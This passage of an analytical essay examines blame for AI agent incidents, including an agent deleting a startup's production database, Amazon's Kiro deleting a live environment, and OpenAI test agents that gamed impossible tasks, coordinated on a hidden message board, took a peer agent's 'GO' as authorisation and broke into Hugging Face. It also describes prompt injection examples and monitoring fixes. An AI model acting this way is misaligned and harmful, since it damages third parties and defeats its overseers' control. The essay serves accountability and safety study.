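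The outage lasted 30 hours. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, then helped restore the data within an hour of joining the online discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). If that is accurate, Railway could undo a deletion its customer had thought permanent. A delay before permanently deleting a volume, or a clear notice that recovery was possible, would have made the agent's mistake far less frightening.

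### Kiro

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon makes, sells and uses. In mid-December 2025 it was involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division. GeekWire describes two accounts of what happened. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee told the newspaper that this and a second outage were "small but entirely foreseeable".

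Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It argued that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with a person typing commands.

The two versions are more compatible than they sound. Nobody has disputed that Kiro had too much access, and Amazon didn't deny in its statement that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The company's argument shows that the outage couldn't have happened without broad access, which is also true of the PocketOS incident, but it doesn't show that the agent made no difference. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment too, but might not have, since most engineers know that deleting a live system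 to repair it is drastic.

"User error" is also a misleading name for what Amazon described. The engineers who ran Kiro were its users, but setting up roles and deciding who reviews changes were Amazon's jobs as the deployer. After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production. Until then, Kiro reportedly had an operator's permissions with no such review, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The fix also suggests that the fault was the deployer's, since Amazon changed the rule for everyone when it could have just retrained one engineer.

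Amazon had a commercial reason to avoid mentioning AI, because it sells these tools to its cloud customers. It called the report of a second outage at Amazon Web Services "entirely false", and then a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial was accurate about Amazon Web Services but didn't help readers understand what had happened in the rest of the company.

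A similar argument followed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that the reference had disappeared before the meeting it was written for. That could have been a cover-up or just a correction to a draft. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer in that case had followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) quotes Amazon's conclusion that its systems let a "user error" have a broader impact than it should have.

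This case resembles the invoice with the inflated late fee, except that no one planted the false statement. It came from a wiki page that the tool could reasonably rely on. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance afterwards. The engineer made the final decision, but a company that gives staff a tool that answers from internal documents is responsible for keeping those documents current.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

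In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. This was not a prompt injection, because no instruction planted by an outsider caused it. It is relevant to the question of fault because OpenAI had trained the models, built the test environment, deployed the agents and given them their tasks, which leaves very few other parties to blame.

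The test was ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and bring back a code as proof. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards of its public products, to measure what the models could do, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence:

- **Late May:** A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that the company had not allowed.
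- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
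- **8 July:** Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- **19 to 21 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate. It linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Headlines called the agents "rogue", a term still in dispute. The best evidence of the agents' aims comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one at Redwood Research, a safety research group. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

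Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the required code without doing the task, but they reasoned on the assumption that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject it. They went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues consider this a more important motive than stealing answers. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the code they already had.

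The agents were cheating at a test, and there is little sign that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face. But their instructions did not ask for the attack, and many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task, then went ahead. This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases for blaming the model's conduct. Some agents refused to take part, which suggests that joining was not inevitable.

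OpenAI had nevertheless made such conduct more likely. It had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent that rarely gives up will tend to try stranger and stranger things when it is given a task it cannot solve.

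One exchange resembles an embedded instruction. An agent about to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face paused after noting in its reasoning that its instructions didn't cover an outside company. A second agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, noting that "GO authorization arrived!" The second agent had no more right to authorise this than the supplier in the invoice example had to ask for the client list. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

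The decisions to continue are harder to excuse than the training. Staff on call on 27 June had learned that agents were talking to each other through a channel that should not have existed, yet the run went on. They could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, and a test of hacking skill will naturally set off security alarms. The July restart came after a more serious discovery. OpenAI says that the leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, although one of its teams had seen it in May and its responders had identified it in June. The failure therefore looks more like a company not passing on what it knew than one person's bad call. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the June alert. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

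OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". It isolated the main model, stopped work on it, paused some training of other models and tightened its test environments. It also now requires automated monitoring of the models' reasoning in tests like this one. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, and an alert is only useful if somebody acts on it. A second change better addresses the need to act by requiring staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under such a rule, staff would have had to justify letting the run continue on 27 June.

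### Who spoke first, and who had the records

The company with the fullest records seldom gave the first public account. Crane published his account while Railway held the logs of its own system. The Financial Times, not Amazon, brought the Kiro outage to public attention. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

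Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could have explained the attack alone. They connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI found that its agents had held credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced in its own response. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted it with OpenAI's public explanation, which then consisted of seven bullet points. But Hugging Face's logs covered only what had reached its servers. The decision of 27 June was in OpenAI's records, and OpenAI described it in a technical report on 26 August, five weeks after first admitting its part.

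Even a careful early account of an incident can implicate the wrong people. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists the corrections Hugging Face made to its reconstruction. In one, on 30 July, Hugging Face clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in OpenAI's use of it.

Wijk and colleagues independently investigated what the agents did, but the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. This gap matters for blame because most of what is known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI. The investigators spent six days at the company's offices and saw about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

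Amazon's account of the Kiro outage is harder still to check. Its statement gives a conclusion but no logs, so an outsider can't tell whether somebody misconfigured the role by accident or set it up as the team intended. That is partly why the "user error" explanation has persisted. Cline's code, by contrast, was public. Anyone could look up which tools it had given the agent, so it was hard for Cline to blame the model.

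The claim that the AI did it has held up at PocketOS and OpenAI, but only for the last step. Later details showed that people had also contributed: PocketOS had a token with excessive permissions, and OpenAI staff had judged an alert safe to leave. Explanations that blame wrongly set access have held up too, but the company offering the explanation had usually set the access itself.

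## What do the butler and employee comparisons show, and where do they mislead?

Amazon defended Kiro by comparing it to any other developer tool. Many arguments about who is at fault for an agent's actions rest on a comparison like this. Much of their persuasive force comes from the comparison, because people already have firm opinions about foolish servants and careless employers, so the choice of comparison usually determines who gets blamed.

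### Whom each comparison blames

In a version that circulates online, a butler carries letters to his employer's desk. An envelope arrives with an order written on the outside, telling the butler to make fifty copies and post them to his employer's friends. The argument is that any butler would ignore the order, but an AI agent would start copying. Nobody would call the employer reckless for letting a butler handle the post, so on this view the model is to blame.

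*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security by the computer security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, describes an imaginary drive-through customer who orders a burger and fries and also tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash. The worker has a harder job than the butler, who never has to act on the post and can safely ignore everything written on it. The customer resembles the supplier in the invoice example more closely than the letter-writer does, because a customer is entitled to order food, as a supplier is entitled to ask for payment. The worker has to notice that the demand for cash goes beyond that.

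Schneier and Raghavan credit the drive-through worker with instincts about risk, norms learned from dealing with other people, and training in the restaurant's procedures. They also describe an "interruption reflex", which makes people stop and think when something feels wrong. They argue that models lack this reflex, and they criticise the people who build them, calling overconfidence and eagerness to please "training choices" and the missing reflex "a deficiency in engineering". For the drive-through, they recommend an agent trained narrowly on food orders that passes everything else to a manager.

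People who blame the deployer prefer to compare the agent to a new employee who gets the keys to every room on the first morning. If a caller then talks the recruit into sending out the client list, most people will want to know who handed over the keys. The example illustrates the principle of least privilege, and Hardy's confused deputy makes a similar point with a program in place of the recruit. In this comparison, unlike the butler one, the employer should expect gullibility.

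Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compared advanced models to a more senior employee. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that he wanted companies to treat such a model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and to ensure that an authorised person could always stop it mid-task. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) had already warned that some workplace agents might become double agents, and said that proper controls would protect against them.

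The insider comparison applies even to a capable agent, since banks put limits on their best traders too. But it suggests disloyalty, and a model that forwards the client list because of a hidden instruction probably hasn't become disloyal. The comparison also suits companies that sell agents, because it treats the agent as the buyer's insider, and firms are expected to control their own insiders.

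Amazon's version treats the agent as simply a tool. If a carpenter saws through a water pipe, nobody blames the saw. But makers sometimes have to redesign their tools. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* gives the example of the telephone network, which people could once control by whistling into the phone because voices and control commands shared a channel. That ended when AT&T redesigned its switches, and a system that sent the commands separately became standard in the 1980s. The whistlers were misusing the network, but telling customers to be more careful with their phones would not have fixed the flaw. So even if the agent is treated as a tool, its manufacturer may be responsible.

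The comparison with a saw also fits some agents badly, because a saw doesn't search for anything on its own. The agent at PocketOS searched for a credential to use.

### Would a person have refused?

The butler and drive-through comparisons both assume that a person would have refused. Charles Hofling and colleagues tested something close to this in 1966, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. They had a researcher telephone 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He called himself Dr Smith, a doctor none of them had met, and told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. Hospital rules didn't allow nurses to give medication on a telephoned order, and the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list. Dr Smith said he was in a hurry and would sign the form when he arrived.

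Of the 22 nurses, 21 began to comply before a hidden observer stopped them. The drug was a harmless placebo. About half of those who complied said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the overdose, and the rest had assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. Some language models fail in roughly similar ways, either missing an injection or detecting it and following it anyway.

The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would have refused. This comparison is imperfect because most of the 33 were students and none had an impatient doctor on the phone. But anyone who says what a sensible butler would do with the envelope is, like them, predicting behaviour without being in the situation.

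A 1977 study by Rank and Jacobson had nearly the opposite result. Only two of the 18 nurses they telephoned with an order for an overdose prepared to give it. The caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. All three conditions differed from Hofling's study, so nobody can say which mattered most. A familiar doctor's name should, if anything, have made the order more persuasive, so the difference probably came from the familiar drug or the chance to ask a colleague.

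Other research also suggests that obedience depends heavily on the situation. In a 2020 simulation of emergencies involving children, reported by Simply Psychology, 24 of 48 hospital teams followed a wrong drug order from someone playing a senior doctor. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% continued to the maximum voltage. The rate depended partly on how legitimate the experimenter seemed and how far away he was. People haven't obviously become more defiant since. In one condition of an experiment in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 participants pressed every switch they were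 told to.

All these people obeyed someone who seemed entitled to give the order. Neither the writing on the butler's envelope nor the line in the invoice is presented as coming from someone like that, and none of this research shows that a butler or a clerk would obey it. The invoice line reads like a request from a supplier, which an ordinary clerk would probably have queried. The comparison with a person therefore counts most heavily against the model when the attacker doesn't pose as anyone in authority, since people are a much less reliable benchmark when the attacker poses as the boss.

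Schneier and Raghavan admit that people are fooled all the time, but they still call current models far more gullible. That claim is hard to test without specifying which people, which model and which trick. Attacks on the most resistant models now rarely succeed in tests, while nearly all the nurses in Hofling's experiment began to obey Dr Smith, but the attacks were too different for the rates to be comparable.

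### The publisher's emails

In *Peebles Media Group Ltd against Patricia Reilly* (2019), the Scottish judge Lord Summers had to decide whether an employee should pay for obeying a fraudster. In October 2015, Reilly, a credit controller whose main duty was chasing unpaid debts, received emails that seemed to come from her managing director, who had just gone on holiday. Over three working days, the fraudster asked for four payments totalling £193,250.

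Reilly's line manager made the first payment and Reilly made the others. Both clicked past a fraud warning on the bank's website that described fake emails from company directors. The judge said the warning "could have been written for this transaction".

Reilly did stop to ask, as the interruption reflex would suggest. When she couldn't match the payee's misspelt name to the official register of companies, she left the real director a voicemail asking her to call back, but the director didn't. Reilly also emailed a list of possible companies to the sender of the instruction, who was the fraudster, and he or she chose one. The bank's fraud team later flagged the last day's payments, but the bank released the money once Reilly confirmed that she had made them.

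The bank recovered about £85,000. The publisher dismissed Reilly, demoted her line manager and sued Reilly for the remaining £107,984. The judge accepted that employees must use reasonable skill and care, but held that Reilly had not breached that duty by obeying the emails. She was covering for absent colleagues and was entitled, to some extent, to follow her line manager's lead. The publisher appealed and lost. Scottish Legal News' *Publishing company defrauded of over £193,000 fail to appeal decision* quotes the appeal court's finding that Reilly was "neither trained nor experienced in the payment of creditors".

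The judge did find one breach. Reilly had moved money between the publisher's accounts, without being asked, so that the last payments would go through. He held that the loss wasn't a natural consequence of this, so she owed nothing. Her breach was acting on her own initiative rather than following what looked like an order. By that standard, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database would be judged more harshly than the email assistant.

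The decision is a weak basis for any general rule, since SCL's *Employees' Contractual Duties of Care in the Face of Whaling Attacks* (2020) describes it as the first reported case of its kind from a UK court. It also concerned a person posing as the boss, which the supplier in the invoice example did not do. Still, the court decided that an employee who obeyed a stranger four times had been careful enough, which undermines the argument that an agent must be at fault because a careful employee would have known better.

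### The restaurant's phone call

A Kentucky court dealt with a crueller fraud, in which someone posing as a police officer telephoned fast-food restaurants between 1994 and 2004 and persuaded managers to search and abuse their own staff. The hoax worked more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone, as Judge Acree recounted in *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn, Donna J. Summers, and Kim Dockery* (2009). In April 2004, managers at one restaurant obeyed a caller for more than three hours. They held an eighteen-year-old employee in an office without her clothes and, on the caller's instructions, fetched a man, who sexually assaulted her.

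McDonald's blamed the people who had obeyed the caller. ABA Journal's *$6.1 M Award in McDonald's Strip Search* reports that its lawyers attributed the incident to poor judgement by the restaurant's management. The company also said it had given managers guidance about hoax calls before 2004, according to ABC News' *McDonald's Response*. But its legal department had documented the earlier calls, and the appeal court held that the evidence supported the conclusion that the company had consciously decided not to warn restaurant staff.

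The jury found McDonald's negligent, but not the two managers. It awarded the victim about $1.1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages, and the appeal court upheld both. The assistant manager who had taken the call also won damages, because McDonald's had not warned her. But she had a criminal conviction for her part in the incident, and the court thought that some of her own distress might fairly be due to lapses in her judgement.

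The jury split the fault equally between McDonald's and the unknown caller. But the trial judge made McDonald's pay the caller's share as well as its own, and the appeal court agreed, partly because the caller had never been a party to the case.

Other courts may not follow this. Overlawyered's *strip search hoax*, a commentary on the case, notes that courts have generally thrown out similar lawsuits against restaurants. The reasoning is more useful than the result. Experts on both sides agreed that the staff had complied because people have a strong instinct to obey apparent authority, and McDonald's had trained its staff to cooperate with the police. McDonald's knew that someone was exploiting that training, so it should have told the staff.

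The Scottish judge took a different view of the publisher's failure to train Reilly, because this type of fraud was fairly new in 2015 and he didn't think the publisher could have foreseen that she would end up handling payments alone. An employer's duty to warn therefore depends on what it knows or ought to know. A company selling an email assistant in late 2026 is much closer to McDonald's than to the publisher, because security agencies and model developers have described prompt injection for years. The owner of the small firm may be closer to the publisher, unless the software company passed the warnings on.

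### How an agent differs from an employee

An employee can usually tell a supplier's words from a manager's without help. A model depends on tags that the application attaches, so the application developer has a duty to tag text correctly, which has no real equivalent in an office. If the tags are right and the text doesn't pose as anyone in authority, the model's failure to tell the difference is worse than a person's would be, and this counts against the model developer. The difference between model and person is smaller when the attacker impersonates somebody. Reilly trusted a familiar name on an email, as an agent in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment did in a chat.

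**Pausing to ask.** Nurses often check doctors' orders in pairs, according to *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* (2024), although the checks sometimes lapse on busy wards. An agent will ask only if someone has given it a way to ask and its training leads it to do so. If the email assistant had no way to query the supplier's request, the application developer is to blame for that. The question must also reach the right person. Reilly's question went to the fraudster, and an agent that replies to a suspicious email to ask whether it is genuine would make the same mistake.

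**Remembering past tricks.** An employee who has fallen for a fake invoice will probably be warier of the next one. An agent that starts each session with an empty prompt doesn't remember earlier attacks, so the same trick can work again the next morning. But the developer can train the next version of the model on the attack and so improve every copy of that version, which no employer can do for its staff. The deployer therefore has to keep records and report attacks, and the developer has to act on the reports. McDonald's head office had records of the hoax calls, but they didn't help a manager who had never been told about them.

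The hoax caller had to deal with people who reacted differently from one another. A cook at the restaurant called the situation unacceptable and refused to take part, though he did nothing to stop it. Later, a maintenance worker and several others recognised the fraud. A firm that runs ten copies of one model has much less variety. The copies won't always respond identically, but they share weaknesses, so using one to check another gives limited protection. This puts more responsibility on the model developer, since a weakness it leaves in place affects every customer at once. It also makes the choice of model more important than the choice of any one employee.

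Agents can act much faster than employees. The Scottish fraud lasted from Friday to Tuesday, which gave the director several days to return a voicemail, while PocketOS's agent took nine seconds to delete the database. A supervisor can often step in while an employee is making a mistake, but may see an agent's mistake only after it has happened. The deployer therefore has to do much of its supervision in advance, by limiting what the agent can do and delaying actions that can't be reversed. The power to stop an agent mid-task, which Nadella wants, helps only if the task lasts long enough for someone to use it. An agent can also read far more messages in a day than a clerk, so it may make more mistakes even if its error rate is lower.

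Fear of blame can make an employee more careful, but a model has no wages, career or home to lose. The nurses in the 2024 study checked orders partly because they feared legal trouble and damage to their standing at work. Reilly lost her job, and BBC's *Employee who fell for £200k email scam* reports that she had been unable to earn a living for four years and was afraid of losing her home. A developer can train a model to behave differently, but a firm that publicly blames its agent puts no pressure on the agent and may reduce the pressure on itself. Whether a model could deserve blame is a separate question from whether blaming it would prevent the next leak. Fear can also do harm in people, since the nurse study found that nurses tended to hide their errors.

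McDonald's both trained its staff to cooperate with the police and put them to work. With an AI agent, one company usually trains the model to follow instructions and another deploys it. The closest human parallel is perhaps a temporary agency worker, whom the firm can brief and restrict but can't retrain. It would be unfair to expect the small firm to correct a weakness in the model itself, but the firm still chose the assistant and gave it access to the client list. The developer also remains involved in a way that a former teacher does not, because it can replace the model with a new version while the firm is using it.

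### What a careful employer would have done

An employer who hires someone to handle the post is expected to choose a suitable person, explain the job, limit their access and check their work. These duties carry over to agents, although the firm in the invoice example would need the software company's help to meet them. When choosing an assistant, the firm's owner could ask which model it uses, how often attacks have succeeded against that model and which safeguards are switched on. A software company that couldn't answer would be a poor choice, like an applicant with no references.

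Instructions matter more than the employee comparison suggests. An AI assistant may need a written rule against sending the client list to strangers, which most clerks don't need because they understand that the list is confidential. The owner could write that rule in a minute, but it wouldn't replace limits on the assistant's access. Someone at the firm should also review what the assistant has sent, which may catch a pattern of small errors even if it comes too late to prevent the first leak.

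How much of this the owner should have done depends on the size of the firm and the product it bought. A bank can test an agent before connecting it to customers' accounts, but a business with four employees mostly relies on the default settings. If those settings gave the assistant access to everything, the software company made that decision, even though we would blame the employer if the assistant were a new employee.

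None of this supports the further argument that the agent is to blame, and the firm is not, because a good employee would have refused. McDonald's made a similar argument about real people, whom a court could judge and punish, and still had to pay. An employer may also have to pay for its employees' wrongs under vicarious liability, even if it was not careless itself. It would be odd if a firm could avoid liability more easily by blaming software than by blaming an employee.

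Giving the job to a clerk would not have made the firm safe either. The appeal court in Reilly's case said it might seem extraordinary for a business to pay large sums to strangers without an invoice. A strict rule that nobody could make such a payment without a matching order would have protected the publisher better than expecting its credit controller to spot a fake email. Similarly, a mail system that blocks the client list from going to an unknown address would stop the leak whether a person or a model tried to send it.

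## Can a model itself be at fault?

The Scottish court could ask whether Reilly had been careless because nobody doubts that an employee can be, but it is less clear that a language model can. Most philosophical accounts of blame require that someone controlled what they did, knew what they were doing, and could respond to reasons. People don't blame a man who breaks a vase because someone pushed him into it, a nurse who injects a drug that the manufacturer mislabelled, or a two-year-old who empties a handbag into the bath. A model that obeys an embedded instruction seems to meet each condition in part, which supports arguments both for and against blaming it.

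### Control

The model in the invoice case produced the request to send the client list. Nobody overrode its output, and another model with the same tools might have refused. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, use a finer division from the psychologist Mark Alicke, which separates how directly an act produced the outcome, whether the actor behaved freely and on purpose, and whether the actor wanted and foresaw the result. The model's role was direct, since its tool call came just before the leak. Its behaviour was purposeful at least in the sense that it picked the right file and address. But there is little sign that it wanted a stranger to have the list.

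Some attacks also weaken the model's control over its own behaviour. The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested seems to have worked because the model treated it as its own. If a fraudster could plant a thought in a clerk's head that felt like the clerk's own, most people would excuse the clerk. A model that obeys the invoice has a weaker excuse, because the invoice contained only a plain request.

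People don't choose their upbringing, just as the model had no say in its training. Anyone who thinks people are responsible anyway needs some other reason to excuse the model.

### Awareness

A clerk who wrote "this is probably a scam" on an invoice and then paid it would deserve a good deal of blame, and models sometimes do something similar. Dong and colleagues found turns in which a model's written reasoning identified the risk of an injection but the model took no defensive action. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face had noted that the attack was outside their task.

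Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, warn against reading such text as evidence of intention. In their view, an agent's written reasoning only reflects which outputs are plausible given its training data and its input. That is a good reason to distrust the confession from PocketOS's agent, but it doesn't refute the injection results, because Dong and colleagues also detected injections from the model's internal activations. Information about the attack was therefore present whatever the model wrote. A probe can't show whether a model is aware of that information in the way a clerk is aware of a suspicious invoice.

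A model that mistakes a stranger's text for the user's doesn't know that it is following a stranger's instructions. In people, ignorance is a poor excuse if it comes from carelessness, such as ignoring a warning. But the developer decides what a model's training on injections contains, so any carelessness behind the model's ignorance is the developer's.

### Responding to reasons

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza divided this capacity into two abilities that a responsible person has, recognising good reasons and acting on them. Models show both to some extent. For example, the reminder that Dong and colleagues added stopped most attacks on one small model, much as one would hope a reminder would work on an employee.

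The forged reasoning experiments are the strongest evidence on the other side, because the style of a justification mattered far more than whether it made sense. A clerk who released confidential files for a nonsensical reason whenever the caller used the right tone of voice would not be weighing reasons. People also give in to tone, as Hofling's nurses did, but the nurses could understand afterwards what had gone wrong and could presumably remember it on their next shift.

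A model therefore has all three capacities only in a limited and unreliable form. That is enough to say it made a mistake, but probably not enough to say it deserves resentment or punishment. Anyone who thinks blame requires consciousness will want much more evidence before blaming a model.

### Finding a fault in a brake

A mechanic can find a fault in a brake without blaming it. In 1962 the philosopher P. F. Strawson drew a related distinction between attitudes such as resentment, which treat someone as a participant in a relationship, and an objective attitude, which sees them as something to manage, treat or train. People who deal with a failed agent mostly take the objective attitude. An apology from the model would repair nothing, and they retrain, restrict or replace it instead.

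Unlike a brake, a model can break a rule, because developers publish standards for how their models should treat a stranger's instructions. When a model violates those standards, "the model was at fault" is a fair description of its performance. But that doesn't settle who deserves blame, just as investigators who find that a car's brakes failed usually go on to examine the factory, the garage and whether the driver ignored warning noises.

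### The argument over "rogue" agents

Critics fear that finding an AI agent at fault could excuse its maker. The term "rogue" angers them most. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) called it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is great for clickbait and obscures more important issues.

At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. He said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026). Companies announce that agents broke loose, he said, but the audit trails often show that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He concluded: "The man who wielded the hammer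 ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson sees humanlike language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability.

Ferguson's conclusion is better than his hammer comparison. The instructions given to the Hugging Face agents had not asked for an attack on an outside company. In the invoice case, the attacker told the agent to send the list, while the manager had asked only for help with the overnight messages. The comparison also draws attention to whoever swings the hammer and away from whoever made it. Two years earlier, Ferguson had objected when the FTC penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews, on the grounds that other people would be the ones misusing it. WCBM describes him as holding designers responsible too, but the hammer comparison gives no reason to do so.

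Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, make a more careful case, drawing on a report they wrote for Princeton University. They replace "model misalignment" with "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards that a company can be held accountable for. They apply this to OpenAI's conduct over the 64 days from 26 May, when the message board was first sighted, to 29 July, when the company found a last copy of a model still running, nine days after linking its agents to the break-in. They also point out that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of the work. They argue that an investigation that starts from the model's behaviour will "risk building the company's defense for it".

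The worry is reasonable, because a company would much rather discuss its model's puzzling behavior than its own decision to restart a test. OpenAI described its models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is accurate but leaves out who set up the tasks. But Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues go too far when they describe outputs as simply the result of human processes and decisions. Humans made thousands of decisions about these models, and only some of those decisions made a break-in more likely. An investigator has to look at how the models behaved to identify which ones.

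In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety depends largely on the context in which people use a model, which the model often doesn't have access to. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with everything malicious on the page it links to. A model could avoid writing such emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people keep treating safety as a property of models because it would be convenient if it were one. A company would then be liable only if its model's guarantees failed.

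Their essay is mainly about people who misuse models, and they say the argument applies less strongly to prompt injection. That seems right. The model reading the invoice couldn't determine whether the supplier was genuine, but if the application developer had labelled the line properly, it did have a tag showing that the line came from outside. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it. This is plainly true for embedded instructions, since both better training and a check on recipients reduce leaks.

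### Why the model's tendencies still matter

In the Gray Swan competition, models given the same scenarios and tools differed widely in how often they obeyed an attacker. Differences in access can't explain this. The models had different tendencies, or dispositions, which doesn't imply that any of them has a mind.

The Hugging Face incident is a weaker example. OpenAI reported that two models took part in the intrusion, but that an internal research model mainly drove it. This may reflect a difference in how the models tend to behave, or only in their tasks and the number of copies running.

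Investigators have to study these tendencies to prevent the next incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give prompt injection as one example and argue that existing reporting processes don't collect enough information, such as users' prompts, to understand why agents fail. If the firm in the invoice case only tightened its mail settings, nobody would learn that the model obeys requests phrased as record-keeping, and other firms using the same model would stay exposed.

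An explanation of this kind can also strengthen the case against the maker. OpenAI trained its research model to be highly persistent and then gave it tasks it couldn't solve, so saying "the model was too persistent" also criticises how OpenAI trained and tested it. In a September 2026 brief on the incident, the UN's scientific panel on AI used words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, and said that this behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Tucker and colleagues object that the panel did not keep to this caution about language, for instance when it wrote that agents "willingly" took a risk for the benefit of the group. They also object that it gave most of its attention to technical fixes and too little to liability. Those complaints are fair, but they don't refute the panel's basic position.

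### How people divide the blame

Two groups of researchers have tested how ordinary people react to talk of the model's fault, which partly determines whether such talk protects companies.

Carro and Lagnado gave British and American participants short stories in which someone loses money because of hacked bank accounts. Participants rated the blame of each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could have given everyone full marks. Between 50 and 90 people judged each version. The average ratings for four versions were:

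| Story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 47 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 26 | 94 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 57 | 87 |

People blamed the AI less than they blamed a human who made the same decision, but they still blamed it a lot. The second story is the closest to an embedded instruction, with the attacker as the person who gives the order. It suggests that most people would blame the attacker first but still blame the agent to some extent. The comparison is loose because the person giving orders in the story was the AI's own user.

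The researchers then changed how they described the AI. In the version where the user only asked for money, they split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. The user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. A company that explains an incident as an interaction between many components may therefore make the people involved look less responsible, even if the explanation is accurate. Participants still thought the developer had contributed about as much to the harm as the AI had.

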